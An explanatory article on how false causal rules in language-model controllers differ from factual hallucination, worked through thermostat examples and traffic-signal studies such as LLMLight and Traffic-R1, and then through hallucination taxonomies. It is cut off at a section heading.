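# False causal rules in language-model reasoning about control tasks, and how they differ from factual hallucination

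## Control tasks, causal claims and the ordinary meaning of hallucination

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to produce more text, and its output can be wrong in different ways. A model may say that the Treaty of Versailles was signed in 1921. The correct year is 1919, which anyone can look up in an encyclopedia. Suppose instead that a model controls a water tank whose level is too high. It writes that opening valve B will lower the level, and it opens the valve. But valve B feeds the tank, so the level rises. An encyclopedia can't be used to check the model's claim, because it doesn't describe this particular valve.

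The wrong year is a factual hallucination, a fluent but false statement of a particular fact. The claim about the valve is a false causal rule. A causal rule is a general claim about what an action or event causes, and this one does not hold in the system the model is reasoning about. The error about the year does not grow, but the model uses the valve rule again: because the level is still too high, it now recommends opening the valve further. ChatGPT-3.5 made this kind of causal error when it stated that releasing the lanes with the fewest vehicles would most improve traffic.

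### A thermostat as a control task

In a control task, a system called the controller repeatedly observes a situation and chooses actions that change it. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the controller the "agent" and everything outside it the "environment". A room thermostat is one of the simplest everyday examples of a controller.

The *state* is how things stand at a given moment: say 18°C in the room and 0°C outside. The *observation* is whatever part of the state reaches the controller, here a sensor reading of 18. A simple thermostat gets no reading of the outdoor temperature, or of the window that someone left open upstairs. The *action* is to switch the heating on or off. The *transition rule* gives the next state from the present state and the action. For this room, suppose that every half-hour the room loses a tenth of the difference between inside and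 outside, and that the heating adds 3 degrees if it is on:

next temperature = present − 0.1 × (present − outside) + 3 (if the heating is on)

With the heating on, the temperature goes from 18 degrees to 18 − 1.8 + 3 = 19.2, and with it off, the temperature falls to 16.2. The *reward* is a number that scores the result. If the reward is minus the distance from a target of 20 degrees, it is −0.8 for 19.2 and −3.8 for 16.2. The loop then repeats from the new temperature.

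A *policy* is the mapping from what the controller observes to the action it takes. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on below 20 degrees and off otherwise. Starting from 18, it heats the room to 19.2 and then 20.3, switches the heating off, and lets the room cool to 18.3. The temperature then keeps rising and falling around the target.

Transition rules outside a worked example usually involve chance. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, describe a command to turn off the lights that works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves them on because of network delay or a system error. In their version of the loop, the controller's score is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A policy has to do well over the whole run, and an action that looks good for the next half-hour may do badly over the day.

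The designer of a thermostat works out once that heating warms a room and wires the policy to match. A language model controlling the heating receives the reading as text, has to work out what each action would do, and then outputs an action as text. Lin and colleagues describe the model as forming a plan from its goal and its "belief state", a running estimate of a situation it cannot fully observe, and then turning the plan into an action. Many models write out their planning before giving an answer or action, and this text is called written reasoning or chain of thought. For a cold room it might read, "The reading is 18, the target is 20, heating raises the temperature, so switch it on."

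The causal rule in that passage is "heating raises the temperature". If the rule is reversed, the controller leaves the heating off at 18 degrees, and the room cools to 16.2, then 14.6, then 13.1, although every reading is accurate and every step follows from the rule. A model that misread 18 degrees as 21 would also leave the heating off, but its error would be a false fact, which the next reading could correct. A model could have both the reading and the rule right and still plan badly, for instance by starting the heating an hour too late for the people coming home. Written reasoning may also contain a correct rule while something else determines the action, in which case changing the written rule would not change what the model does.

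### Causal rules as claims about intervention

High readings on a thermostat's sensor almost always coincide with warm rooms. But if someone points a hair dryer at the sensor, the reading climbs to 30 and the thermostat switches the heating off, so the room gets colder. Observing a high reading is therefore good evidence that the room is warm, even though forcing the reading up cools the room.

A causal claim is about the effect of an intervention. *Causal Models* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an intervention as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the other causal processes alone. The hair dryer does roughly this to the reading. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(Y | X) for the probability of Y given that one has observed X, and P(Y | do(X)) for the probability of Y given that someone has intervened to make X true.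 To claim that heating warms the house is to claim that P(warm | do(heating on)) is higher than P(warm | do(heating off)). Neither of these is the same as P(warm | heating on), which is how often the house is warm on days when the heating happens to be on.

A correlation and the corresponding causal effect can have opposite signs. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (Brulé, 2017) gives a three-variable model in which this happens, which can be illustrated with a heated house. Half the nights are cold, and the owner turns the heating on every cold night and only then. On three mornings in four, the weather alone determines whether the house is warm: it is warm after a mild night and chilly after a cold one. On the fourth morning, the heating alone determines this, so the house is warm if the heating was on and chilly if it was off.

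| Heating | Chance of a warm house when one observes this setting | Chance of a warm house when one imposes this setting |
|---|---|---|
| On | 25% | 62.5% |
| Off | 75% | 37.5% |

The left-hand figures are P(Y | X). The owner runs the heating only on cold nights, and after a cold night the house is warm only on the one morning in four when the heating determines its temperature. The right-hand figures are P(Y | do(X)), where the heating is set regardless of the weather. If a timer runs the heating every night, the house is warm on 5/8 of mornings. Half the nights are mild, so the weather makes the house warm on 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 of mornings, and the heating makes it warm on another 1/4. If the heating is always off, the house is warm on only 3/8 of mornings. Someone who took a causal rule from the owner's records would wrongly conclude that heating cools the house, and would turn it off in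 winter.

Brulé finds the same reversal in a medical study of 700 people with kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases, and a less invasive procedure that goes in through a puncture succeeded in 83%. But doctors had sent most of the large stones, which are harder to treat, to surgery. Among patients with small stones surgery did better, by 93% to 87%, and among those with large stones it did better again, by 73% to 69%. To estimate what would happen if everyone had surgery, one takes its success rate for each stone size and weights it by how common that size is among all 700 patients:

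P(success | do(surgery)) = 0.93 × 357/700 + 0.73 × 343/700 ≈ 0.83

The same calculation for the puncture procedure gives about 0.78, so the ranking of the two treatments reverses. This correction is valid only if stone size, and nothing else, affected both the doctors' choice and the outcome. Brulé points out that, even with identical counts, the correction would have been a mistake if the two groups had been patients with and without an infection that the treatment itself made more or less likely. Telling these situations apart requires information beyond the counts.

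Sometimes the association vanishes when someone intervenes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a potassium deficiency makes a woman likely to eat bananas and to get migraines. She has a migraine on about 65% of the days she eats a banana and 12% of other days. If she decides for herself whether to eat the banana, her chance of a migraine is 26% whether or not she eats it.

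Causes are especially hard to infer from records of a control system, because good control can remove the correlation between the controller's output and the variable it controls. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller holding a variable steady against random disturbances. The controller's output acted directly on the variable, yet the correlation between them was 0.002. The correlation between the output and the disturbance, which had no direct link, was −0.999. Similarly, when a thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C, the boiler works harder as the night gets colder, so the records seem to show that the boiler responds to the weather and has no effect on the room.

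Observation is still a decent guide to causes much of the time, which is part of why people trust it when they shouldn't. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), a set of exercises on the same household problem, shows that someone who records the outside temperature, the heating setting and the inside temperature, and analyses all three together, can recover the true effects as long as the control is imperfect, because the owner's small errors in setting the dial act as accidental experiments. Outright reversals are also the less common case. When Brulé drew linear models at random, about 12% showed one, though he warns against putting weight on the exact figure.

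### What "hallucination" ordinarily means

The word "hallucination" came into this field through machine translation. Neural translation systems wrote much smoother sentences than the statistical systems before them, but some of these sentences had little to do with the original. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites an early comparison which found, before the word was in use, that the neural systems tended to "sacrifice adequacy for the sake of fluency". *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (Yan, 2022) describes hallucinated translations as fluent sentences that are barely related to the source. Some were not even fluent. In one example from *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), the translation of a German passage on everyone's basic right to choose an occupation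 and a place of training begins "the privacy of any other claim, extraining standards".

Researchers on automatic summarization adopted the word "hallucination" and made it stricter in one respect. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), they counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained anything that the input document did not support, even if the addition was true. Later, people began asking language models questions without giving them a source document, and answers were judged against facts about the world instead. A model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature is hallucinating in this later sense, because Jon Fosse won the prize.

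The older sense is still in use, and the two senses can classify the same sentence differently. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might mark that as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might mark it correct. They are using different reference worlds. A reference world is the source of truth specified for judging the model's claims, such as a document, a database or a simulator. Factual hallucination, now the everyday meaning, is judged against the real world and includes wrong dates, invented citations and prizes attributed to the wrong novelist. Somebody has usually written down the right answer. For valve B, the closest thing to a written answer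 is a plumbing diagram, and if there isn't one, somebody has to open the valve and see what happens.

### What a model can learn about causes from text

A language model that has never touched a valve can still offer something about valves, because people write down what actions do and models learn from the writing. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of altitude and temperature. One can learn that air gets colder with altitude by taking measurements in many places and inferring the relationship. Language models instead learn it from the Wikipedia article, which gives the conclusion without the measurements.

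A theorem in causal inference guarantees that observational data cannot uniquely determine causal statements without added causal assumptions. Text is observational data for a model, since the model did not run the experiments. But text can get around this limit because it contains sentences such as "opening the drain lowers the level", which report the result of an intervention. Zečević and colleagues call this a loophole, since the missing assumptions are already in the data. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), a paper on using language models to choose experiments, makes the same observation about scientific prose. Textbooks are full of claims about what happens when one fixes or changes a variable, and each such claim makes a model more likely to produce similar claims in similar contexts.

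*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* treats the causal patterns that models learn from text as a resource, because scientific text was written by people who understood the real causal structure. Zečević and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees this for text in general, so a model will learn false statements along with true ones. They also conclude that language models "cannot be causal", a much stronger claim that isn't needed to explain a mistake about a valve. Both papers seem right about what models can learn from text, and which point matters more depends on what people have written about the subject. In home heating, for example, a boiler that is either on or off gives the same heat whether the dial is set to 21 or 28, so the higher setting doesn't warm a cold room any faster. Many people believe it does, and a model can learn from a sentence recommending 28 as easily as from one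 explaining why it won't help.

Even a true causal rule may describe a different system from the one being controlled. "Opening the valve lowers the level" is correct for a valve that drains a tank and wrong for one that fills it, and a model that has learned both facts still has to determine which kind it is dealing with. Many current models also learn by trial and error, acting in software environments and receiving rewards, so some of their causal rules have been tested in practice. A model may well have learned in training what a particular command does to a file, but it has not learned what valve B does to this tank.

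## Traffic signals: the claim that releasing the emptiest lanes relieves congestion

The claim about the emptiest lanes comes from an experiment in *Large Language Models as Traffic Signal Control Agents* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, first posted December 2023), which tested whether general-purpose language models could run the lights at city intersections without any training for the job. The system, LLMLight, describes an intersection in words, asks a model which lanes should get the next green light, and carries out the answer in CityFlow, an open-source traffic simulator. GPT-4 did about as well as the best specialised controllers of the time. ChatGPT-3.5 did far worse, and its written reasoning included the claim that the lights should release the lanes with the fewest vehicles.

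### How the simulated lights work

The simulation reproduces the streets of two city districts, one in Jinan with 12 intersections and one in Hangzhou with 16, and its vehicles follow recorded traffic. One recording, Jinan 1, has 6,295 vehicles in an hour. Each intersection has its own controller, which receives data only about the lanes at that intersection.

Each of the four roads that meet at an intersection has a lane for going straight and a lane for turning left. The controller chooses among four *phases*. A phase is a pair of lanes that can have a green light together without their traffic colliding, such as the left-turn lanes from the north and south. After 30 seconds of green, three seconds of yellow and two seconds of red on all sides, the controller chooses again. Vehicles may turn right at any time, regardless of the lights.

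For each phase, the model receives the number of vehicles queuing at the light (CityFlow counts a vehicle as queuing if it moves slower than 0.1 metres per second) and the number still approaching, with a rough indication of how far away they are. It is not given the simulator's transition rule, which determines how many vehicles get through and how many new ones arrive. The prompt also contains no record of earlier choices, so if a green light did nothing for the traffic, the model cannot trace that result to its own decision.

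Lai and colleagues wrote several versions of the prompt. The basic version gives only the situation and the question. Another adds a hint, which they call commonsense knowledge, that congestion depends mostly on the vehicles already queuing and that distant vehicles are not urgent. The hint also includes the instruction "You MUST pay the MOST attention to lanes with long queue lengths". ChatGPT-3.5 received this hint and still wrote that the phase with the fewest vehicles would help most.

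### One intersection and three rules

The intersection in question had these vehicles at it:

| Phase | Lanes that get a green light | Queuing | Approaching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETWT | East and west, straight on | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| ELWL | East and west, turning left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| NTST | North and south, straight on | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| NLSL | North and south, turning left | 7 | 3 | 10 |

A controller that follows the hint picks NLSL, which has the longest queue, at seven vehicles. Those vehicles have also waited the longest, 84 seconds on average. While they leave, the other seven queued vehicles wait.

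Two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model, gave priority to approaching vehicles. That rule selects NTST, which releases two queuing vehicles and leaves 12 waiting. Lai and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow instructions, because Llama 2 applied the goal of relieving the most congested lanes but counted the wrong vehicles. The choice still helps traffic somewhat, because some of the approaching vehicles can cross without stopping.

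ChatGPT-3.5's rule of releasing the lanes with the fewest vehicles selects ELWL. No vehicles are queuing there, so all 14 queuing vehicles stay where they are for the whole green. The only vehicle that could benefit is in the segment farthest from the light. A more detailed prompt for the same intersection gives its distance as 133 to 267 metres and an average speed of 11 metres per second, so it would arrive 12 to 24 seconds into the green and be the only vehicle to cross.

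GPT-4's answers about this intersection also contain errors, but of another kind. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 added up all the vehicles in each phase, whether queuing or approaching. By that count ETWT and NLSL tie at 10, but GPT-4 gave ETWT only 6 because it mistook the queue in one lane for the queue in both. In the printed trace, it also gave NTST 42 vehicles instead of 9. It then chose NLSL as the fullest phase, which was the right choice despite the two factual errors and a rather crude rule.

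Another factual error did change GPT-4's choice. One version of the prompt includes an instruction to avoid sending vehicles onto roads that are already crowded. GPT-4 rejected NLSL on the ground that some of its vehicles would join the crowded road south. According to the table in the prompt, vehicles from those two lanes go east and west, as the ETWT vehicles do, and those roads were nearly clear. NLSL also had the longer queue, so it was the better choice by GPT-4's own standard, but GPT-4 chose ETWT. Its causal rule, that vehicles sent onto a full road add to the congestion there, was sound. Rereading the prompt is enough to find this mistake, but it would not have helped ChatGPT-3.5, because the only fact its rule needed, that ELWL had the fewest vehicles, was true.

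### Why the false rule compounds

A small calculation shows what happens when a controller applies the false rule again and again. It is an illustration with invented traffic, not data from the study. Take two phases, A and B, with queues of 7 and 5. At each step one of them gets a green light, which clears up to 10 vehicles, and then 3 new vehicles join each queue:

next queue = max(0, present queue − 10) + 3 with a green light

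next queue = present queue + 3 with a red light

| After step | Emptiest first: A | Emptiest first: B | Longest first: A | Longest first: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 19 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 37 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The emptiest-first controller starts with B because B's queue is shorter. The green clears B, so B is again the shorter queue at the next step and gets the next green too. A never gets one. Over ten steps, this controller lets 32 vehicles through, while the longest-first controller lets 63 through with the same number of greens. Even choosing a phase at random would keep the queues from building up, since each phase would get a green about every second step and a green can clear more vehicles than arrive in two steps.

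Better readings would not help here, since the controller already counts every queue correctly at every step. By contrast, a longest-first controller that misreads A's queue at the start as 4 instead of 7 gives B the first green, and the queues become 10 and 3. At the next step it reads the counts correctly and gives A the green, leaving 3 and 6. The queues then alternate as they would have without the error, and after ten steps this controller has also let 63 vehicles through.

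Serving the smallest demand first works in some other systems. If a shopper with one item goes ahead of a shopper with a full trolley, the average wait falls because the small purchase takes less time. But in LLMLight, a green light lasts 30 seconds whether it serves one vehicle or seven. The study doesn't show where ChatGPT-3.5 got its rule, but if it came from a system like a checkout, it would be a true causal rule applied to the wrong system.

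Unlike in the illustration, arrivals at real intersections vary, so another phase will sometimes become the emptiest and get a turn. Serving the longest queue first is also only a rule of thumb, and it can fail when the road ahead is full. Max pressure, a method Pravin Varaiya published in 2013, accounts for this. It compares the queue behind the light with the queue on the road ahead and gives the green to the phase where the difference is greatest. It needs no training or language model, which makes it a useful baseline.

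### Travel times, queues and waits

Lai and colleagues scored each controller by average travel time, average queue length and average waiting time at the lights. All the language models in this table had the hint about long queues. The fixed timer runs through the phases on a set schedule, and the random controller picks phases at random.

| Controller | Jinan 1: travel time (s) | Jinan 1: queue | Jinan 1: wait (s) | Hangzhou 1: travel time (s) | Hangzhou 1: queue | Hangzhou 1: wait (s) |
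|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 597.62 | 687.35 | 99.46 | 621.14 | 295.81 | 96.06 |
| Fixed timer | 481.79 | 491.03 | 70.99 | 616.02 | 301.33 | 73.99 |
| Maxpressure | 281.58 | 170.71 | 44.53 | 325.33 | 68.99 | 49.60 |
| Llama-2-13B | 508.72 | 567.61 | 169.67 | 427.37 | 152.18 | 157.47 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 536.79 | 952.93 | 155.62 | 463.04 | 181.95 | 191.87 |
| GPT-4 | 275.26 | 160.93 | 46.61 | 318.71 | 62.84 | 58.09 |

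On Jinan 1, ChatGPT-3.5 produced longer travel times than a timer that ignores traffic, and its average queue was 39% longer than the random controller's. With the same prompt, GPT-4 produced slightly shorter travel times than Maxpressure.

The Hangzhou 1 results are harder to interpret. Compared with the fixed timer, ChatGPT-3.5 cut travel time by a quarter and shortened queues, but vehicles waited 2.6 times as long at the lights. The emptiest-first rule could produce this combination by giving quiet lanes a green almost at once while vehicles in a busy lane wait for minutes. However, Llama-2-13B shows the same combination, and Lai and colleagues attribute a different mistake to it. Long waits are a sign that a controller is neglecting some lanes, but different mistakes can cause that neglect.

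### How much one written answer can show

Lai and colleagues print only one example of ChatGPT-3.5's reasoning. In a one-hour run, the model makes about 100 decisions for each intersection, or about 1,200 across the 12 intersections in Jinan, and they do not report how often it gave the same reason. They ran the model at temperature zero, which makes it give nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. The printed answer is therefore probably not a result of random sampling, but this tells us little about what the model wrote for other combinations of vehicles.

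ChatGPT-3.5 probably did not apply the rule everywhere, because its average travel time was shorter than the random controller's on all five recordings. In the two-queue illustration, a strict emptiest-first controller does much worse than a random one, and such a controller would be unlikely to do consistently better than chance in CityFlow. Running a plain emptiest-first program on the same recordings would be an easy way to check. If its results resembled ChatGPT-3.5's, the case for blaming the rule would be much stronger.

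Problems other than the false rule may also explain ChatGPT-3.5's poor results. The most elaborate prompt in the study asks the model to simulate traffic forward in steps, working out how far vehicles can travel in 30 seconds, which of them will reach the light, and how much waiting time will build up in each lane if the light stays red. With this prompt, ChatGPT-3.5's travel time on Jinan 1 rose from 536.79 to 786.93 seconds, and it did worse than the random controller on all five recordings. Both Llama 2 models got worse too. These steps lead to the right answer, so a model that chooses worse when given them is probably making mistakes in the calculation. Similar mistakes may have hurt ChatGPT-3.5 with the shorter prompt as well. The study never varies the rule while holding everything else fixed, so its results don't show how much a false rule, miscounted vehicles and incoherence each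 contributed to the 536.79 seconds.

Later tests of ChatGPT-3.5 gave quite different results, so the 2023 failure was not common to every model with that name. *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a travel time of 315.95 seconds for ChatGPT-3.5 on Jinan 1, only 12% slower than Maxpressure, but does not state the prompt or the model version. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5-turbo with 15-second greens, which makes the absolute times hard to compare, but the model easily beat the fixed timer, with 337.32 seconds against 453.41.

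The printed answer is therefore solid evidence that a model wrote a false causal rule even though its prompt contained accurate counts and the correct rule. It is weak evidence of how much congestion the rule caused, and it cannot show whether the rule led the model to choose that phase. Lai and colleagues suggested that the flaw might be a form of hallucination, but whether it is depends on how the word is defined.

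### Putting the right rule into the prompt, or into code

Lai and colleagues first tried to fix the problem by supplying the missing knowledge in words. They measured the effect most fully with GPT-4, in a variant of the system where the model writes a Python function that chooses the phases. On Hangzhou 1, average travel time was 337.85 seconds with the basic prompt, 313.68 with the hint about long queues and 308.65 with the instructions for forecasting waiting time. The average wait fell much more steeply, from 105.73 seconds to 59.11 and then 27.76.

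The gains depended on the traffic. On Jinan 1, the queue hint cut travel time from 282.21 seconds with the basic prompt to 276.17. The forecasting instructions did not improve travel time, which was 282.41 seconds, but they cut waits from 68.28 seconds to 32.95. When GPT-4 chose phases directly instead of writing a program, the forecasting instructions gave shorter waits than the queue hint on all five recordings and shorter travel times on four.

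A hint gives the model a correct causal rule to copy. GPT-4 copied it, writing that NLSL had the most queuing vehicles and would therefore bring the most relief. ChatGPT-3.5 was given the same hint and wrote the opposite. Hints therefore help models that already reason well enough to use them, and a designer can't assume that a model is using a correct rule just because the prompt contains one.

Having the model write a program also lets an engineer test the rule before it controls any lights, by giving the function the counts from the intersection above and checking whether it returns NLSL or ELWL. The function will apply the same rule at every decision. A model that reasons afresh every 35 seconds may not, so checking one of its answers doesn't verify the next. Testing the function on a few intersections would still miss a rule that goes wrong only in unusual traffic.

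### Training on good decisions

In later work on LLMLight, Lai and colleagues trained smaller open models, named LightGPT. They first had GPT-4 control the simulated lights and recorded its reasoning and choices. They then filtered these records with a learned value function, a separate network that estimates how well traffic will flow in the long run after each possible choice. The smaller models learned to imitate the records that passed the filter. In a second stage, called critic-guided refinement, the models produced several answers for the same situation, the value function scored the choices, and training made the better-scoring answers more likely.

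This training discourages the emptiest-first rule, because a choice that leaves 14 vehicles standing would normally get a poor score. However, the value function scores only the chosen phase, not the reasoning that precedes it. GPT-4's answer with the basic prompt could therefore pass, because it chose a good phase, NLSL, even though it had attributed 42 vehicles to another phase. A model trained on such records learns to reproduce the bad reasoning along with the good choice. For comparison with their own system, Zou and colleagues trained a version of LLMLight on another controller's actions, with explanations that GPT-4 wrote afterwards. Those explanations played no part in the controller's choices, yet the trained model's time on Jinan 1 was 274.47 seconds, almost exactly the same as Maxpressure's.

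Zou and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model, Traffic-R1, differently. Their dataset paired each of 3,000 traffic situations with one approved action. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, proposed the actions, and a simulator measured their effect on vehicle speeds. Two human experts reviewed each proposal, and experts replaced the ones that failed. Zou and colleagues left reasoning out of the dataset so that Traffic-R1 would develop its own. In the first stage of training, the model earned a reward for choosing the approved action and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. In the second stage, it controlled the lights on a simulated grid of 16 intersections, and its reward depended on the queues and waiting times that followed.

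The second stage tests the model's policy by intervention. If the model keeps a busy lane on red, the queue grows and its reward falls, so a policy built on the emptiest-lanes rule would do badly. On Jinan 1, Traffic-R1 had a travel time of 270.34 seconds, against 274.34 for Maxpressure and 281.58 for GPT-4o under the same conditions. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the model's stated reason is true. Zou and colleagues print a sample answer in which Traffic-R1 picks NTST because vehicles are approaching in the nearest segment of the southern lane, which it treats as a sign that vehicles are waiting there. Approaching vehicles are by definition still moving, so the inference doesn't hold, but the choice may well have been right, since those vehicles would soon have had to stop at a red light.

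Zou and colleagues also tested Traffic-R1 on 200 incidents from traffic departments' records, treating what human traffic managers had done as the correct answer. The model matched them 85% of the time. It would be hard to infer a causal rule from these answers. For an accident in the eastbound lane that is causing heavy congestion, the listed response is a green for east-west traffic, but for vehicles that have spun out in the westbound lane, it is a green for north-south traffic. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as whether the lane is blocked or merely slow. A model can match both answers without having learned those reasons, so its score would not show whether it had learned them.

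Traffic-R1, first tested in simulation, now runs at 10 major intersections in a large Chinese city. Zou and colleagues compared it with the existing procedure there by alternating the two each week for six weeks, and average queues at busy hours fell from 34.5 to 31.3. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in the version published in July 2026, reports that the system reduced queues by more than 5% and halved the operators' workload. For routine traffic, the model drafts the next day's plan from forecasts, and the authorities review and revise it before use. The trial therefore measured the model together with its human editors. If the model drafted a plan that favoured empty lanes, an official could change it, and the mistake would not appear in the queue figures.

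*OracleTSC* (Jacob, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the difficulty of learning from traffic when most single decisions barely change congestion and their effects arrive late. The two-queue illustration has the same feature. After one step, emptiest-first leaves 13 vehicles and longest-first leaves 11, a difference that ordinary variation in arrivals could easily hide, but after ten steps the totals are 40 and 9. OracleTSC subtracts a threshold from the traffic reward so that the model does not learn from very weak signals. It also trains the model to give a high probability to the answer it chooses, which makes its decisions more consistent across attempts. Applied to LLaMA3-8B, the method reduced travel time by 75% and queues by 67% compared with the untrained model. The policy also carried over to an intersection with a different layout, where travel time was 17% lower and queues were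 39% shorter.

Consistency is useful in a traffic controller, but a model can also apply a false rule consistently. In OracleTSC, only the reward from the traffic can favour true rules over false ones. The large improvement suggests that it does so for the choice of phase. The improvement is much weaker evidence about the explanations, which Jacob and colleagues present as a way for such systems to gain public trust.

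### Forecasts, critics and checks on explanations

Guo and colleagues took part of the causal reasoning away from the language model. Their system, HeraldLight, includes a module called Herald that learns from the simulator how long a queue of a given length takes to clear. It then predicts queues up to 40 seconds ahead and suggests how long each green should last. In its simplest form the suggestion is

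green time = (vehicles in the longer lane) × (average seconds for one vehicle to leave) + a small correction

A language model uses these figures to choose both the phase and the length of the green, which is no longer fixed at 30 seconds. HeraldLight had a travel time of 234.64 seconds on Jinan 1, against 277.01 for LLMLight in the same comparison. The flexible timing accounts for some of the improvement, since DynamicLight, which also varies the length of its greens but uses no language model, had a travel time of 238.61 seconds.

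Herald's formula is a causal rule about how a green light affects a queue, which Guo and colleagues derived from measurements of the simulator. It would limit the damage from an emptiest-first choice, since a lane with no queue would get only a short green, but the busy lane would still not get a green. The language model still chooses the phase, and good forecasts do not ensure that it chooses well. When Guo and colleagues gave the forecasts to an untrained Llama-3.1-8B on the busiest Hangzhou recording, it failed to complete the task, as it had without them. After training on ChatGPT's decisions, the same model completed it with a travel time of 303.58 seconds.

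HeraldLight also adds a critic, a stronger language model that rewrites bad answers and scores both versions. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more probable, and travel time on that recording fell a little further, to 297.85 seconds. Because the critic rewrites the reasoning as well as the choice, it could replace a false causal rule with a true one. But in the published procedure, it receives only answers that the system has already marked as failures.

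Guo and colleagues report that hallucinations fell from 558 in 6,048 decisions (9.23%) to 9 in 5,525 (0.163%). They count an answer as a hallucination if it is repetitive, breaks the task's constraints or is incoherent in context. A fluent paragraph recommending ELWL, a permitted phase, because it has the fewest vehicles would meet neither of the first two criteria, and judges could disagree about the third. The drop therefore shows that the model almost stopped producing broken output, but not how often it gave a false reason in an otherwise sound answer.

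Shi (April 2026), in *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction*, describes a system intended to score the explanations themselves. A forecasting network predicts the queue, waiting time and occupancy of each lane. A formula calculates a weighted sum of these for each phase and proposes the phase with the highest total. The language model then accepts or adjusts the proposal and explains the decision. A final filter enforces the safety limits, such as a green of 10 to 45 seconds. The main causal rule, that the phase with the greatest predicted demand should go next, is in the formula, where an engineer can read it. The model can still propose a different phase, and the filter will allow it if the timing is legal and no pedestrian or emergency vehicle is in the way.

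Shi gives illustrative "explanation validity" rates of 93.5% in balanced traffic, 91.7% in one-directional peak traffic and 89.6% in a sudden surge. The paper says these numbers show the intended format and are to be replaced by real simulation output. The paper counts an explanation as valid if it agrees with the state of the traffic and with the action the system took. This definition is still instructive because it is a natural one for an engineer to choose. ChatGPT-3.5's explanation would have been valid by this definition, because ELWL did have the fewest vehicles and was the phase the model chose.

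## How hallucination taxonomies classify a false causal rule

Lai and colleagues call ChatGPT-3.5's claim about the emptiest lanes a "major logical flaw", and in the next sentence they say it suggests "a significant hallucination issue". For the second description they cite two surveys of hallucination, which sort errors differently. Neither survey has a category for false rules about what an action will do, so the claim has to go in a category meant for other kinds of error.

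### Contradicting the prompt and contradicting the world

The older of the two, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, deals mainly with tasks such as summarization and translation, where the model works from a source text. It defines hallucination as output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content" and distinguishes two types. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 but the article gives 2019. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a remark about vaccine trials in China that the article never mentions.

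In the traffic experiment, the source is the prompt, which stated that queuing vehicles have the greatest effect on congestion. ChatGPT-3.5 chose ELWL, a phase with no queue. The claim is therefore an intrinsic hallucination, although seeing the contradiction takes a small inference because the prompt never mentions the emptiest lanes.

The basic version of the prompt omits this hint and neither supports nor contradicts any rule about which lanes to release. With that prompt, the same sentence would be an extrinsic hallucination, but so would the correct rule that releasing the longest queue brings the most relief. The survey acknowledges that extrinsic content can be true and even helpful. Because its categories depend on what the source covers, someone designing a traffic controller can't use them alone to determine which rule works.

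Later papers use "extrinsic" differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies it to output that contradicts the training data or external reality, which would include the false rule and exclude the true one. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) warns that such inconsistent definitions make it hard to compare hallucination rates between studies.

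Lai and colleagues also cite *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a division better suited to general-purpose models. A *factuality* hallucination conflicts with known facts about the world or makes a claim that nobody can verify. A *faithfulness* hallucination departs from the user's instruction, the supplied context, or the rest of the model's own answer.

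The emptiest-lanes claim fits several of these categories. It states a wrong relation between two real things, releasing the emptiest lanes and relieving congestion, so it can count as a factuality error. It is also a faithfulness error in two ways, because it contradicts the hint's statement that queuing vehicles matter most and violates the hint's instruction to pay most attention to long queues.

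The label "faithfulness error" doesn't capture that the rule is false. If the prompt had wrongly advised releasing the emptiest lanes first, ChatGPT-3.5's answer would have been faithful, but the same 14 vehicles would have stayed at the light. The category also includes Llama 2's answer, which disregarded the same hint but released some of the queue.

The factuality category does cover false claims, and Huang and colleagues include causal ones among their examples. In one, a model writes that building the Eiffel Tower "led to the extinction of the Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed, and that it sparked the global green architecture movement. They classify the claim about the tiger as unverifiable and the claim about architecture as an overclaim. Another example is closer to a causal rule because it is general. A model attributes the disease phenylketonuria to a mutation in the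 hemoglobin gene, when the cause is mutations in the PAH gene. They explain that specialized medical information is rare in training text.

A medical textbook is enough to correct the claim about phenylketonuria, but there may be no written source about valve B. Huang and colleagues count statements that nobody can verify from available sources as fabrications, so without a plumbing diagram, any claim about the valve, true or false, could be a factuality hallucination. Opening the valve would show whether the claim is true, but their definition refers to established knowledge, not experiments.

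### Logical errors

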